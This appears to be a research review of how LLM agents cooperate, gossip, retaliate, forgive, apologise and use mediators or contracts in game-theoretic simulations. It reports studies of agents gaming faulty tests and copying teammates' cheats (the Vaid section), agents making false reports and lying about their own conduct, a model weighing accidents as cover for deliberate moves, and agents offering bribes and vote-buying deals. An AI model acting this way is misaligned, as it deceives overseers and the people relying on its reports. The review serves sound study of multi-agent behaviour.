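Ren and colleagues tested 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini. They prompted half to be selfish and half to be altruistic. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, decided whether to join an energy-saving scheme, and made investments in which one side could break the agreement. The table shows the percentage of cooperation in the last five rounds, averaged over five runs.

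| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Reputation without gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip without reputation | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Most of the benefit came from agents keeping their own record of whom to trust. Gossip added only two to four percentage points, about as much as the results varied between runs. The full system also raised cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 10% to 95% with Qwen3 Plus and from 25% to 95% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

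If all agents still played about equally often, a cooperation rate of 93% means that most of the selfish agents must have been cooperating too. But some agents may have played less often than others, since cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off defectors.

About 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, so the agents had few bad reports to pass on. This may have more to do with the game than with the agents, because leaving the air conditioning on gives neighbours less to complain about than stealing would.

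### Public gossip among selfish agents

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) left out altruists by prompting every agent in their system, ALIGN, to care only about its own long-run total. In the main game, one agent in each pair is the donor and can give up 1 point so that the other gets 5. The recipient then posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. The program keeps every message permanently, and future donors read the log before deciding whether to give.

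Nine agents played 36 rounds, and no pair met twice, so a victim couldn't retaliate against the offender directly and could only warn others. This design isolates the effect of reports, but it also rules out an ordinary feud between two agents.

The table shows how often donors gave, as a percentage. In the last column, donors could also post true or false claims about their own conduct.

| Model | No gossip | Public gossip | Gossip plus donors' own claims |
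|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 94 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 99 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0 | 94 | 73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 15 |
| Kimi K2 | 0 | 73 | 22 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0 | 69 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 71 |

Public gossip helped every model, though the results for the bottom three varied widely across five runs. It helped less in a two-sided version of the game, where Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time. When agents knew which round was the last, the four models Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models gave at most 2% of the time despite the gossip. Reputation also had only a weak effect in CoopEval, so the gains from gossip may depend on the game's design.

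Cooperation also depended on whether the messages had a clear meaning. When recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with no agreed meaning, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20%. Telling the agents that 1 meant approval raised it to 99%.

### When punishing an offender looks like an offence

Zhu and colleagues also proved that gossip can sustain cooperation in an endless game. Let c be the cost of giving, b the benefit of receiving, and γ the value of a point next round relative to a point now. A donor that gives, and then alternates between receiving and giving, earns

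−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²)

A donor that refuses gets nothing from then on, because nobody will help it again. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, which is 0.2 in this game. The main experiments set γ to 0.99. When γ was 0.1, DeepSeek's reasoning mode never gave and o4-mini gave 1% of the time, as the theory predicts.

Under the strategy in the proof, a donor refuses to help any recipient that others have reported for defecting. But this refusal is itself a defection, and the recipient truthfully reports it. Other donors then refuse to help the punisher, and they are reported and refused in turn. One defection could spread this way until no agent has a good reputation. A sensible donor would help the reported recipient to protect its own reputation, so the strategy isn't stable as written. The proof for a game where every agent sees every action avoids this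 problem only because a single defection makes all agents defect forever.

*The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is second-order reputation. A first-order reputation depends only on what an agent did, but a second-order one also depends on the recipient, so refusing a known defector need not count against an agent. ALIGN's messages can explain such a refusal because they are in ordinary language. However, the refused agent writes the message, and it has little reason to be fair.

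The effects of a report are also hard to predict. Lin and colleagues point out that one act changes many third parties' opinions, along branching paths, before it affects the agent's own rewards. Their tests used simpler trained programs instead of language models. Programs trained with standard learning methods ended up treating everyone the same way. Those trained with a method that traced the paths reached 99% of the payoff from full cooperation.

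### False reports

Some agents in ALIGN made false reports without being told to. In one case, Jack donated to Kate, an agent running on Qwen3, but Kate publicly accused Jack of defecting and told others to withhold cooperation. Another agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, praised a donor that had given nothing.

Zhu and colleagues also planted two agents that always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the slanderers, which the researchers attribute to agents checking public reports against their own experience. But because these are averages, an innocent agent could still have lost every partner after being slandered.

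Letting donors describe their own conduct was more damaging. Qwen3's cooperation fell from 69% to zero, and only 36% of its claims were true. Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick also defected often and then claimed to have cooperated. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN still promotes cooperation for most models. That is fair, but cooperation nearly disappeared in three of the eight models once they could lie about their own conduct.

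RepuNet's credibility ratings might help agents spot some false reports, but Ren and colleagues planted none, and bad reports of any kind were rare. False reports are more dangerous in a town where agents can act on a report together, as they did when they voted to kill one of the group in the second season of Emergence AI's simulation.

A false report could also start a feud. If Kate's neighbours had refused to help Jack, Jack would have seen several agents defect for no apparent reason. Jack couldn't retaliate against those agents in ALIGN, but it could in a town.

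### Can an outcast return?

An out-of-date report is harder to catch than a false one, because it used to be true. Neither team reports testing whether an ostracised agent can recover by behaving better.

In RepuNet, an agent that cuts a tie loses its main source of new evidence about its former partner. Favourable gossip can improve its opinion of that partner, but the two must meet again before they can restore the tie. A reformed agent could therefore remain isolated unless the program happens to pair it with someone.

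ALIGN keeps old accusations forever, but it also keeps later praise, and donors can weigh the two differently. Even Kate, who falsely accused Jack, left room for helping him again once he "demonstrates a willingness to reciprocate". An outcast can still do that when its turn comes to donate. But with nine agents and one donor per round, each agent gave or refused only four times in a run, which leaves little time to rebuild a reputation. A better test would run the game for longer, have a persistent defector start cooperating halfway through, and count how many rounds pass before others help it again.

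### Copying an offence

An agent can copy an offence without taking into account who started the quarrel. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this kind of imitation by studying cheating on programming tasks in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each task came with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task. Some cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

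The table shows how often agents cheated after seeing different records of a teammate's work. The rows come from separate experiments with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| A cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

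Rejecting a cheat helped, but a third of the agents that saw one still cheated. The effect also varied between models. After seeing one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated, up from 9%, while the rate for GPT-5.6 Terra rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. (Vaid notes that another team found an earlier Claude model copying cheats more often than GPT-5.5, so this ranking may depend on the task.)

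Vaid then built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code that failed the faulty test. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. If copying caused all of that growth, it multiplied the rate by about 1.4 each round.

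Copying can't explain all the cheating, though. At the start, only the planted cheater's six neighbours could see its cheat, and they made up about 3% of the 191 live agents, so most of the initial 11% must have cheated for another reason. Seeing teammates fail may be one. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record. In Richardson's terms, some of the cheating came from a constant grievance, in this case an impossible test. A planted cheat also doesn't always spread, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second programming problem.

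Unlike violence, cheating on a test has no victim who can retaliate. A teammate's cheating also showed agents a method they might not have worked out for themselves, whereas agents in a town already know how to punch someone. The effect of acceptance seems more likely to carry over to a town, where an agent that sees a theft go unpunished may conclude that theft is allowed there. Vaid's evidence that agents move towards their neighbours' conduct is much stronger than the evidence for normative drift in the mixed world, where Claude's change consisted of three acts by one agent.

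The habit of cheating mostly stayed in the conversation where it began. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Bystanders could also slow the spread. In the networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. In smaller teams, warnings were less effective if the system had already accepted the cheat. In that case 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% when the record didn't label the cheat.

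### One agent that never gives way

In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (October 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues placed up to ten "extremists" in a population of 104 agents and told the extremists to hold their position whatever the others said or did.

In a simulated financial crisis, a single extremist appeared to shift the group's average opinion by 2.80 points on a seven-point scale, almost as much as ten extremists did (2.83). But the baseline was a survey taken before the agents had talked. Discussing a financial crisis for several rounds might have alarmed them even without an extremist, which would also explain why adding nine more made little difference. The same problem affects the comparison between models, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted by 0.90 points and the other three by about 2.8.

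Their prisoner's dilemma is a better test, because the same population also played five rounds without extremists. Adding extremists that always defected lowered cooperation from 95.4% to 83.0% for GPT-5.5, and from 77.9% to 65.4% for GLM-4.7. The lower rates include the extremists' own moves. If there were five extremists, as in the study's standard setup, and everyone played equally often, cooperation among the ordinary GPT-5.5 agents fell to about 87%.

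Some of that fall must be retaliation against the extremists. But an ordinary agent would have played an extremist in only about one in twenty games on average, so refusing to cooperate in all of those games would explain less than five of the eight points. Ordinary agents seem to have begun defecting against each other too, which would account for the remaining three or four points. This is the kind of spillover that r represents, though the estimate is rough and based on three runs. The spillover also resembles the result for GPT-OSS-20B, where one agent with a long memory lowered its whole group's cooperation.

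### Taking sides

There is very little evidence on whether agents take sides in a quarrel between others. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) says that research on how language model agents form coalitions is conspicuously absent. Its 2,400 trials test whether agents can settle into stable groups, which is closer to choosing teammates than to joining a fight.

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives a useful test for factions. Agents must direct more friendly contact or agreement towards others with the same identity label, and the network of contacts must split into communities by label. But the agents in its games share a goal and have no individual rewards to fight over, so the results can't show whether a faction would avenge one of its members.

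Reputation rules could also push bystanders into taking sides. Under some second-order rules, helping a defector counts as a wrong. An agent that stayed friendly with both parties to a quarrel would risk its own reputation, so its safest choice would be to drop whichever party the group had condemned. If the group had split over who was to blame, each side might start shunning the other.

The events needed to study how a quarrel spreads are easy to define. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents, has labels for forming and breaking a coalition, several agents attacking the same victim, and one agent rescuing another. Researchers could use a simulated town's action log to check whom bystanders attacked after each first attack. Attacks on the original attacker would suggest that bystanders were acting on reports of the attack or out of loyalty to the victim, and their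 earlier friendships might help to separate the two explanations. Attacks on uninvolved agents would look more like imitation.

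## Does forgiveness stop a cycle of retaliation?

Either party to a quarrel can end it by letting one offence pass before bystanders join in. An agent with a short memory sometimes does this by accident, whereas an agent that forgives remembers the offence and cooperates anyway. In theory, a little forgiveness does much to stop retaliation. It is less clear how much an agent can safely forgive, and whether language models forgive at all.

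### How much forgiveness is enough?

Suppose two players copy each other's last move, as in tit for tat, but each forgives a defection with probability g. Each also errs with probability ε (epsilon), playing the opposite of what it intended. After its partner cooperates, a player therefore cooperates with probability 1 − ε. After its partner defects, a player cooperates if it forgives and makes no mistake, or if it means to retaliate and cooperates by mistake. The probability is

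q = g(1 − ε) + (1 − g)ε = g + ε − 2gε

Let x be the share of cooperative moves in the long run. A share x of moves follow cooperation and the rest follow defection, so

x = x(1 − ε) + (1 − x)q, which gives x = q/(q + ε)

| Chance of forgiving (g) | Cooperation with 1% errors | Cooperation with 10% errors | Points per round with 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.25 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 64% | 2.52 |
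| 1/3 | 97% | 79% | 2.74 |

(The last column uses Axelrod's payoffs, under which unbroken cooperation earns 3 points a round.)

Without forgiveness, players end up cooperating half the time however rare their errors are, because only another error can end an echo. If players forgive each defection with probability g, a defection provokes another with probability 1 − g, which is the echo's growth factor. Ignoring further errors, one slip then leads to 1/g defections on average, counting the slip itself. That is ten defections when g is 0.1 and three when g is 1/3.

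These figures assume that each reply is as large as the offence. If each reply were 38% larger, as it was among the finger-pressing volunteers, the growth factor would be 1.38(1 − g), and agents would have to forgive about 28% of offences just to stop the quarrel from growing.

### Why generosity has a ceiling

An agent that forgives everything is easy to exploit. Suppose a player defects once and then goes back to cooperating, and its partner forgives a defection with probability g. With Axelrod's payoffs, the player gains 2 points by defecting, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round, the partner retaliates with probability 1 − g, and the player then gets 0 instead of 3, so its expected loss is 3(1 − g). Defecting gains more than it loses on average if 2 is more than 3(1 − g), which means g is above 1/3.

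Constant defection is less tempting than occasional cheating. It earns 5 points when the partner forgives and 1 when it doesn't, or 1 + 4g on average, which beats 3 only if g is above 1/2. Occasional cheating therefore sets the limit on forgiveness. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published the general form of this limit in 1992, for a strategy called generous tit for tat. The limit is lower if the game might end before the partner can retaliate. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the limit falls to about 26%.

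A fixed chance of forgiving also treats a partner's first slip and its fiftieth defection alike. In *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026), the agent looks at the record instead, and forgives as long as the partner is more likely to be an honest player who errs than a hostile one who always means to defect. If t is the agent's initial trust that the partner is honest, it forgives k defections in h rounds when

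k < ½ [h + ln(t/(1 − t)) / ln((1 − ε)/ε)]

With ten rounds, 10% errors and 90% initial trust, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the agent forgives five defections. That is very lenient, since an honest partner would average only one mistake in ten rounds. A partner that deliberately cheated every third round would always be forgiven, because the rule doesn't account for partners who cheat occasionally.

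### Contrition and limited retaliation

A contrite player that defects by mistake accepts the other player's retaliation and doesn't answer it, whereas generosity relies on the victim to let the offence pass. Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod tested contrition in 1995. If two players are using tit-for-tat and A defects by mistake in round 2, B retaliates in round 3. If A is contrite, it cooperates in round 4 instead of defecting again, which ends the cycle.

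A contrite player doesn't need a limit on how often it forgives, because it forgives only retaliation that it provoked. But it has to know that it erred. If player B misreads player A's cooperative move as a defection, A has nothing to be contrite about and will see B's retaliation as unprovoked.

An agent can also retaliate for a fixed time and then stop. Zagorsky, Reiter and colleagues (2013), in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a strategy that defects once after a defection and then cooperates whatever the other player does. When two Forgivers take turns to move, they recover from an accidental defection in three rounds. If they moved at the same time, each would treat the other's retaliation as a new offence and answer it a round later, so the retaliation would continue.

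*Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) describes a strategy that avoids this problem. After an offence by either player, both defect for a limited period, then return to cooperation regardless of what happened in between, so retaliation during that period can't start a new quarrel. The games have a deadline, and the period lasts a set fraction of the time remaining.

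In the ordinary repeated game, a short punishment can deter cheating. A player who cheats gains 2 points once, then loses 2 in every round of mutual defection by getting 1 instead of 3. One round of retaliation cancels the gain only if another round is certain, but two rounds are enough if the chance of another round is always at least 62%.

### Forgiveness among defectors

Whether forgiveness succeeds also depends on the other strategies present. Zagorsky and colleagues let 26 simple strategies compete, with a 5% error rate and the more successful strategies becoming more common. Each act of cooperation took 1 point from the giver. When the recipient gained 3 points, groups led by Forgiver took over in 77% of the starting mixtures. When the recipient gained only 2, this fell to 33%, and grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection, took over in 52%.

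Over 100 rounds, two Forgivers earned 174.8 points each, compared with 104.5 for two tit-for-tat players. But against a constant defector, Forgiver lost 36.1 points, while tit for tat gained 5.1. Forgiver cooperates every other round even if its partner never cooperates in return, much as Kade at first put up with Flora's fires.

Zagorsky and colleagues show that constant defectors can't invade a population of Forgivers if the ratio of benefit to cost is above (2 + ε − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error rate. With 5% errors, this threshold is about 2.3. But forgiving players have to become common first. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), agents adjusted their strategies as they played, and forgiveness collapsed early on. If all agents learned at the same speed, they ended up always defecting. If some learned more slowly, a few stayed forgiving through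 the collapse, and the population later settled on generous tit for tat.

### Were early language models forgiving?

The best-known result comes from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 played ten rounds against a program that defected in round 1 and cooperated from then on. Each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner nothing. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first defection, even though the program kept cooperating. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

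GPT-4 may have been exploiting the program rather than holding a grudge. The program cooperated whatever GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 earned 10 points a round by defecting and would have earned 8 by forgiving. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the program would defect only once, it defected in every round, including the first, which looks more like exploitation.

In a 2023 preprint by Akata, Schulz and colleagues, a language model became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, and it started cooperating again in round 3. Defecting would still have earned more, so the added sentence seems to have changed how the model interpreted the other player's defection, or perhaps the model just took the sentence as a hint to be lenient.

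Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found two other early models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, much more forgiving. They and Llama 3 played 100 rounds against opponents that defected at random, and could see the last ten rounds. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 forgave readily if the opponent defected less than 30% of the time, and Fontana and colleagues judged both to be more cooperative than people. Llama 3, however, cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless the opponent never defected.

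Akata and colleagues used a single offence in a short game whose end the model knew, while Fontana and colleagues used repeated offences throughout a long game. Neither opponent responded to what the model did, so neither study contained a cycle of retaliation that forgiveness could have stopped. The human figures in *Nicer Than Humans* come from earlier experiments in which people played one another, not random opponents.

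Later studies also describe models as kind. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh (2025) entered models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies and found the models generous and quick to respond to provocation. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) report that several open models cooperated more than 80% of the time with changing partners, compared with 28.5% for people. But an agent that meets a new partner each round has no earlier defection by that partner to forgive, so the high cooperation rate is little evidence of how models behave in feuds.

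### Newer models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) measured forgiveness more directly in 25 models. The table shows what percentage of the time some of them cooperated after the other player's last move.

| Model | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5 | 2.8 |
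| GPT-4.1 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and the Claude models strict reciprocators, and says the Claude models forgive enough to prevent permanent mutual defection. That would be true in an endless game, but these games lasted ten rounds. An agent that forgives 4.5% of defections has only about a one in three chance of forgiving even once in nine attempts. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the chance is about 4%. All of the forgiveness rates except Llama's are far below the ceiling of 1/3, so most of the models could forgive much more often without exceeding it.

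The test probably makes the models look less forgiving than they are. The Claude and Gemini models in the table, along with GPT-4.1, played only against fixed strategies. Some of these strategies always defected, and refusing to forgive a constant defector is sensible. The models also played each combination of game and opponent only once, and they knew which round was the last.

Some models seem to forgive deliberately. Liu and colleagues found that models which kept cooperating in long games treated a cooperative move after an early defection as a signal that could repair trust. Developers may also be able to strengthen this tendency. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity associated with forgiveness. When researchers added this pattern while a model responded to short scenarios about past wrongs, another model rated the responses as more forgiving in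 all five games. Subtracting the pattern, which should have lowered the ratings, raised them in some versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so researchers can't yet control the trait reliably.

### Strategies that have to survive mistakes

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) tested how well models plan for errors. They asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies, with instructions to be aggressive, neutral or cooperative, then had GPT-4o turn the strategies into code. These played matches of 1,000 rounds with Axelrod's payoffs. In some matches, the program flipped 10% of moves at random.

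The table shows the average points per round when two cooperative strategies met.

| Model and prompt | No errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, asked to criticise and improve its strategy | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, given a real-life scenario | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude, basic prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude, asked to criticise and improve its strategy | 2.86 | 2.05 |
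| Claude, given a real-life scenario | 2.64 | 2.51 |

With 10% errors, two plain tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points, so most of Claude's "cooperative" strategies did worse than players that never forgive. Claude's strategies must often have punished a mistake more than once. Willis and colleagues note that these strategies frequently compared their own running score with the opponent's. That could explain the repeated punishment, since a player that fell behind through bad luck might keep retaliating to catch up. GPT-4o did best after reading a scenario such as a trade negotiation, scoring 2.74 points, the same as generous tit for tat with forgiveness at its ceiling.

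Errors also helped aggressive strategies spread. Willis and colleagues set up populations of 12 players with equal numbers of each attitude, and let successful players replace others until only one attitude remained. For Claude's self-criticised strategies, the aggressive attitude won 16% of the runs without errors and 37% with them. The researchers suggest that errors make aggression harder to detect, because a deliberate defection could be a mistake. A more important reason may be that the cooperative strategies punished one another's mistakes and so lost most of their advantage. Aggressive strategies still earned less against every kind of opponent, but only by 0.03 to 0.13 points a round, and 37% is close to the one in three expected by chance.

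### A betrayal and a peace offering

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) staged a betrayal between two firms that each choose how much to produce. A firm producing x while its rival produces y earns x(15 − x − y). If each firm responds to the other in its own interest, each produces 5 and earns 25. If they cooperate, each produces 3.75 and earns about 28.

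A Gemini agent and its rival had settled on the cooperative output of 3.75 each when the researchers raised the rival's output to 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The agent retaliated by producing 5. The researchers then cut the rival's output to 2.5, and the agent went back to 3.75.

The rival's cut in output was closer to compensation than to an apology, as Yao and colleagues call it, because the rival sent no message. When its partner produces 3.75, the rival loses about 6 points by cutting its own output from 3.75 to 2.5. The partner gains almost 5 points, about two-thirds of what it lost to the betrayal.

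This is encouraging, but Yao and colleagues show only one such sequence and don't say how many they ran. They also didn't test a rival that returned to 3.75 without the extra concession, so the agent might have forgiven it anyway. In a related game, agents were prompted to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. If this agent had similar instructions, it was partly following them.

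### When is an apology believable?

An explanation would help a victim that can't tell a mistake from a betrayal, but an offender can lie, so models of apology usually require an apology to involve a sacrifice or be hard to fake, as Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) explain in *When It's Good to Feel Bad*. In Payne's nuclear game, Claude considered using accidents as cover for deliberate moves.

Under Axelrod's payoffs, betraying a cooperative partner earns the offender 2 extra points and leaves the victim with 3 fewer. If an apology always brings forgiveness and takes less than 2 points from the offender, an agent can gain by betraying its partner, apologising and doing it again. If the offender instead gives the victim 2.5 points, both end the round with 2.5. That is less than the 3 they would have earned by cooperating, so the offender has no reason to repeat the offence, and the victim recovers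 most of its loss.

Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues (2015), in *Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements*, found a similar threshold in simulations. When an agreement failed, players tended to take revenge. Once they could make costly apologies and forgive, agreements survived even frequent mistakes if the apologies were sincere enough. According to *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, a review of this research, apologies are uncommon between parties that have made no prior commitments to each other, especially if apologising is costly.

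### What happened after agents apologised

In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested apologies between two copies of the same model, repeating the test with four recent models. The researchers told both agents how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had supposedly gone. Each agent could apologise in up to 30 words, saw whether the other had apologised, and then chose its next move. In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also take on some of the other's penalty points.

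The table covers cases where one agent had defected while the other cooperated.

| Model | Offender cooperates after a free apology | Victim cooperates after a free apology | Offender pays compensation | Both cooperate after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 30 | 29 of 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 30 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 14 of 30 | 3 of 14 |
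| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 |

With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, an apology reliably predicted that the offender would behave better, but the victim often retaliated anyway. Compensation may have helped with Gemini. When the compensation option was available, Gemini's offender cooperated in all 30 trials. The victim cooperated in all eight trials where it had received a payment, but in only four of the 22 where it hadn't.

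With Claude, the pattern was reversed. Both agents cooperated in three of 14 trials with compensation and in nine of 16 without. Mistral paid every time, and its victim almost always defected. The size of the payment doesn't explain these differences. The average payment ranged from 3.5 to 5 points, and in two of the three versions of the game the offender had saved only 2 points by defecting, so defecting and then paying that much would have left it worse off.

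These results can't establish what caused the cooperation, because the agents chose whether to apologise and pay. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection of their own, so there is no comparison group without apologies. Measuring the effect would require an experiment that delivers some apologies and payments at random and withholds others.

Still, the experiment suggests that forgiveness depends heavily on the situation. Across the trials with the compensation option, exploited GPT-5.5 agents went on to cooperate 97% of the time, Claude agents 53%, Gemini agents 35% and Mistral agents 2%. In Affonso's games, the same Gemini model had cooperated after only 0.4% of defections. Some of its opponents in those games never stopped defecting, while in this experiment it faced a single offence followed by an apology.

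Some of the broken promises may have been mistakes about labels. The prompts called defection Option A and cooperation Option B, but Claude sometimes proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing Option A. In one trial, it apologised for defecting, took over two of the other agent's penalty points as a gesture of goodwill and recommended Option A. Both agents then defected. This confusion could be one reason why Claude's offers to take over penalty points so rarely led to cooperation.

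## Can a mediator or a binding agreement stop a conflict?

An apology works only if the victim believes it, and compensation works only if the offender chooses to provide it. A third party might solve both problems. Researchers use the word "mediator" for two different kinds of third party. In game theory, a mediator is usually a program that players can ask to decide for them. In everyday speech, it is someone who talks to both sides and tries to calm them or find a deal, and "conciliator" is a clearer name for this role. Agents that hand over their decisions cooperate well in one-off games, but those games contain no quarrel to end. Researchers have tried conciliators on real arguments, with less certain results.

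### Handing over the decision

Tewolde and colleagues let agents delegate their move to a mediator in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation earns 2 points each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector earns 3, and its partner gets nothing. Both agents know the mediator's rule in advance. Under one possible rule, the mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate, but defects for an agent that delegates alone. The table shows what an agent would earn under this rule.

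| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **You delegate** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Delegating to the mediator never earns less than defecting, and it earns more if the other player delegates too. You don't need to trust the other player, because if it defects, the mediator defects for you.

This protection depends entirely on what the mediator does when only one player delegates. If it cooperated in that case too, delegating would be the same as cooperating, and the other player could take 3 points by defecting. A sample prompt from Tewolde and colleagues describes a mediator with this flaw as the winner of a vote among the agents.

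In the trust game and the traveler's dilemma, no mediator can make delegating to it the best reply to everything the other player might do, but a good mediator can make delegating the best reply when the other player also delegates.

### Making defection expensive

A contract leaves the decision with the players but changes what they earn. In the same prisoner's dilemma, suppose both players sign an agreement that anyone who defects pays the other player 2 points. A cooperator now gets 2 points whatever the other player does, because the payment makes up for being exploited. A defector gets 1 point either way. Against a cooperator it earns 3 points and pays 2, and against another defector it earns 1 point and the two payments cancel out. Any payment above 1 point would make cooperation the better choice.

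A binding agreement is similar to the compensation that some agents offered after a betrayal, except that the offender can't decide afterwards not to pay. In Emergence World, nothing enforced the private deals that agents offered one another. The Grok agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When Akkil and colleagues checked such offers in every world against the records, they could confirm only two vote deals, one of which the recipient refunded, and no completed bribes. In the other cases, the payment never arrived, the target voted the other way, or the money was returned. Some agents may have had good reasons to back out of such shady deals, but the results suggest that promises between agents are unreliable unless something enforces them.

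### Contracts and mediators did best

Tewolde and colleagues compared four kinds of mechanism in CoopEval, their benchmark for cooperation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four dilemmas in every possible combination, three times each, with instructions to maximise their own points.

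For mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract and voted on all the proposals. The agents then chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or sign the winning contract. Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, agents changed partners every round. In one version they saw their partner's recent record, and in a more detailed version they also saw the records of the partner's earlier partners.

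The table puts the agents' average earnings on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, detailed | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, simple | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
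| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, five of the six models almost always defected. The oldest model, GPT-4o, was the exception and cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

Contracts outperformed mediation almost entirely because of the public goods game, which has three players. In the two-player games, contracts averaged 0.78 and mediation 0.77. A mediator that cooperates only if everyone delegates to it fails if one player refuses, and adding a third player makes a refusal more likely. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the best move but still chose partly at random, to "stay unpredictable". A contract also needs everyone's consent, but the agents signed contracts more reliably than they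 delegated.

The averages include very unequal results for different models. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude earned 0.85 points on average, less than the 1 point each player gets if all defect. Qwen3-30B earned 1.78, more than the 1.5 each gets if all cooperate, though both models' scores varied a lot between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, so it may have kept cooperating when the contract rewarded others for defecting. In a town, an agreement that leaves one party worse off than no agreement could easily start a new quarrel, even if the group as a whole does well.

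### Why reputation did so badly

Systems in which agents gossip about one another have raised cooperation above 90% in some games, so 0.23 and 0.32 are surprisingly low.

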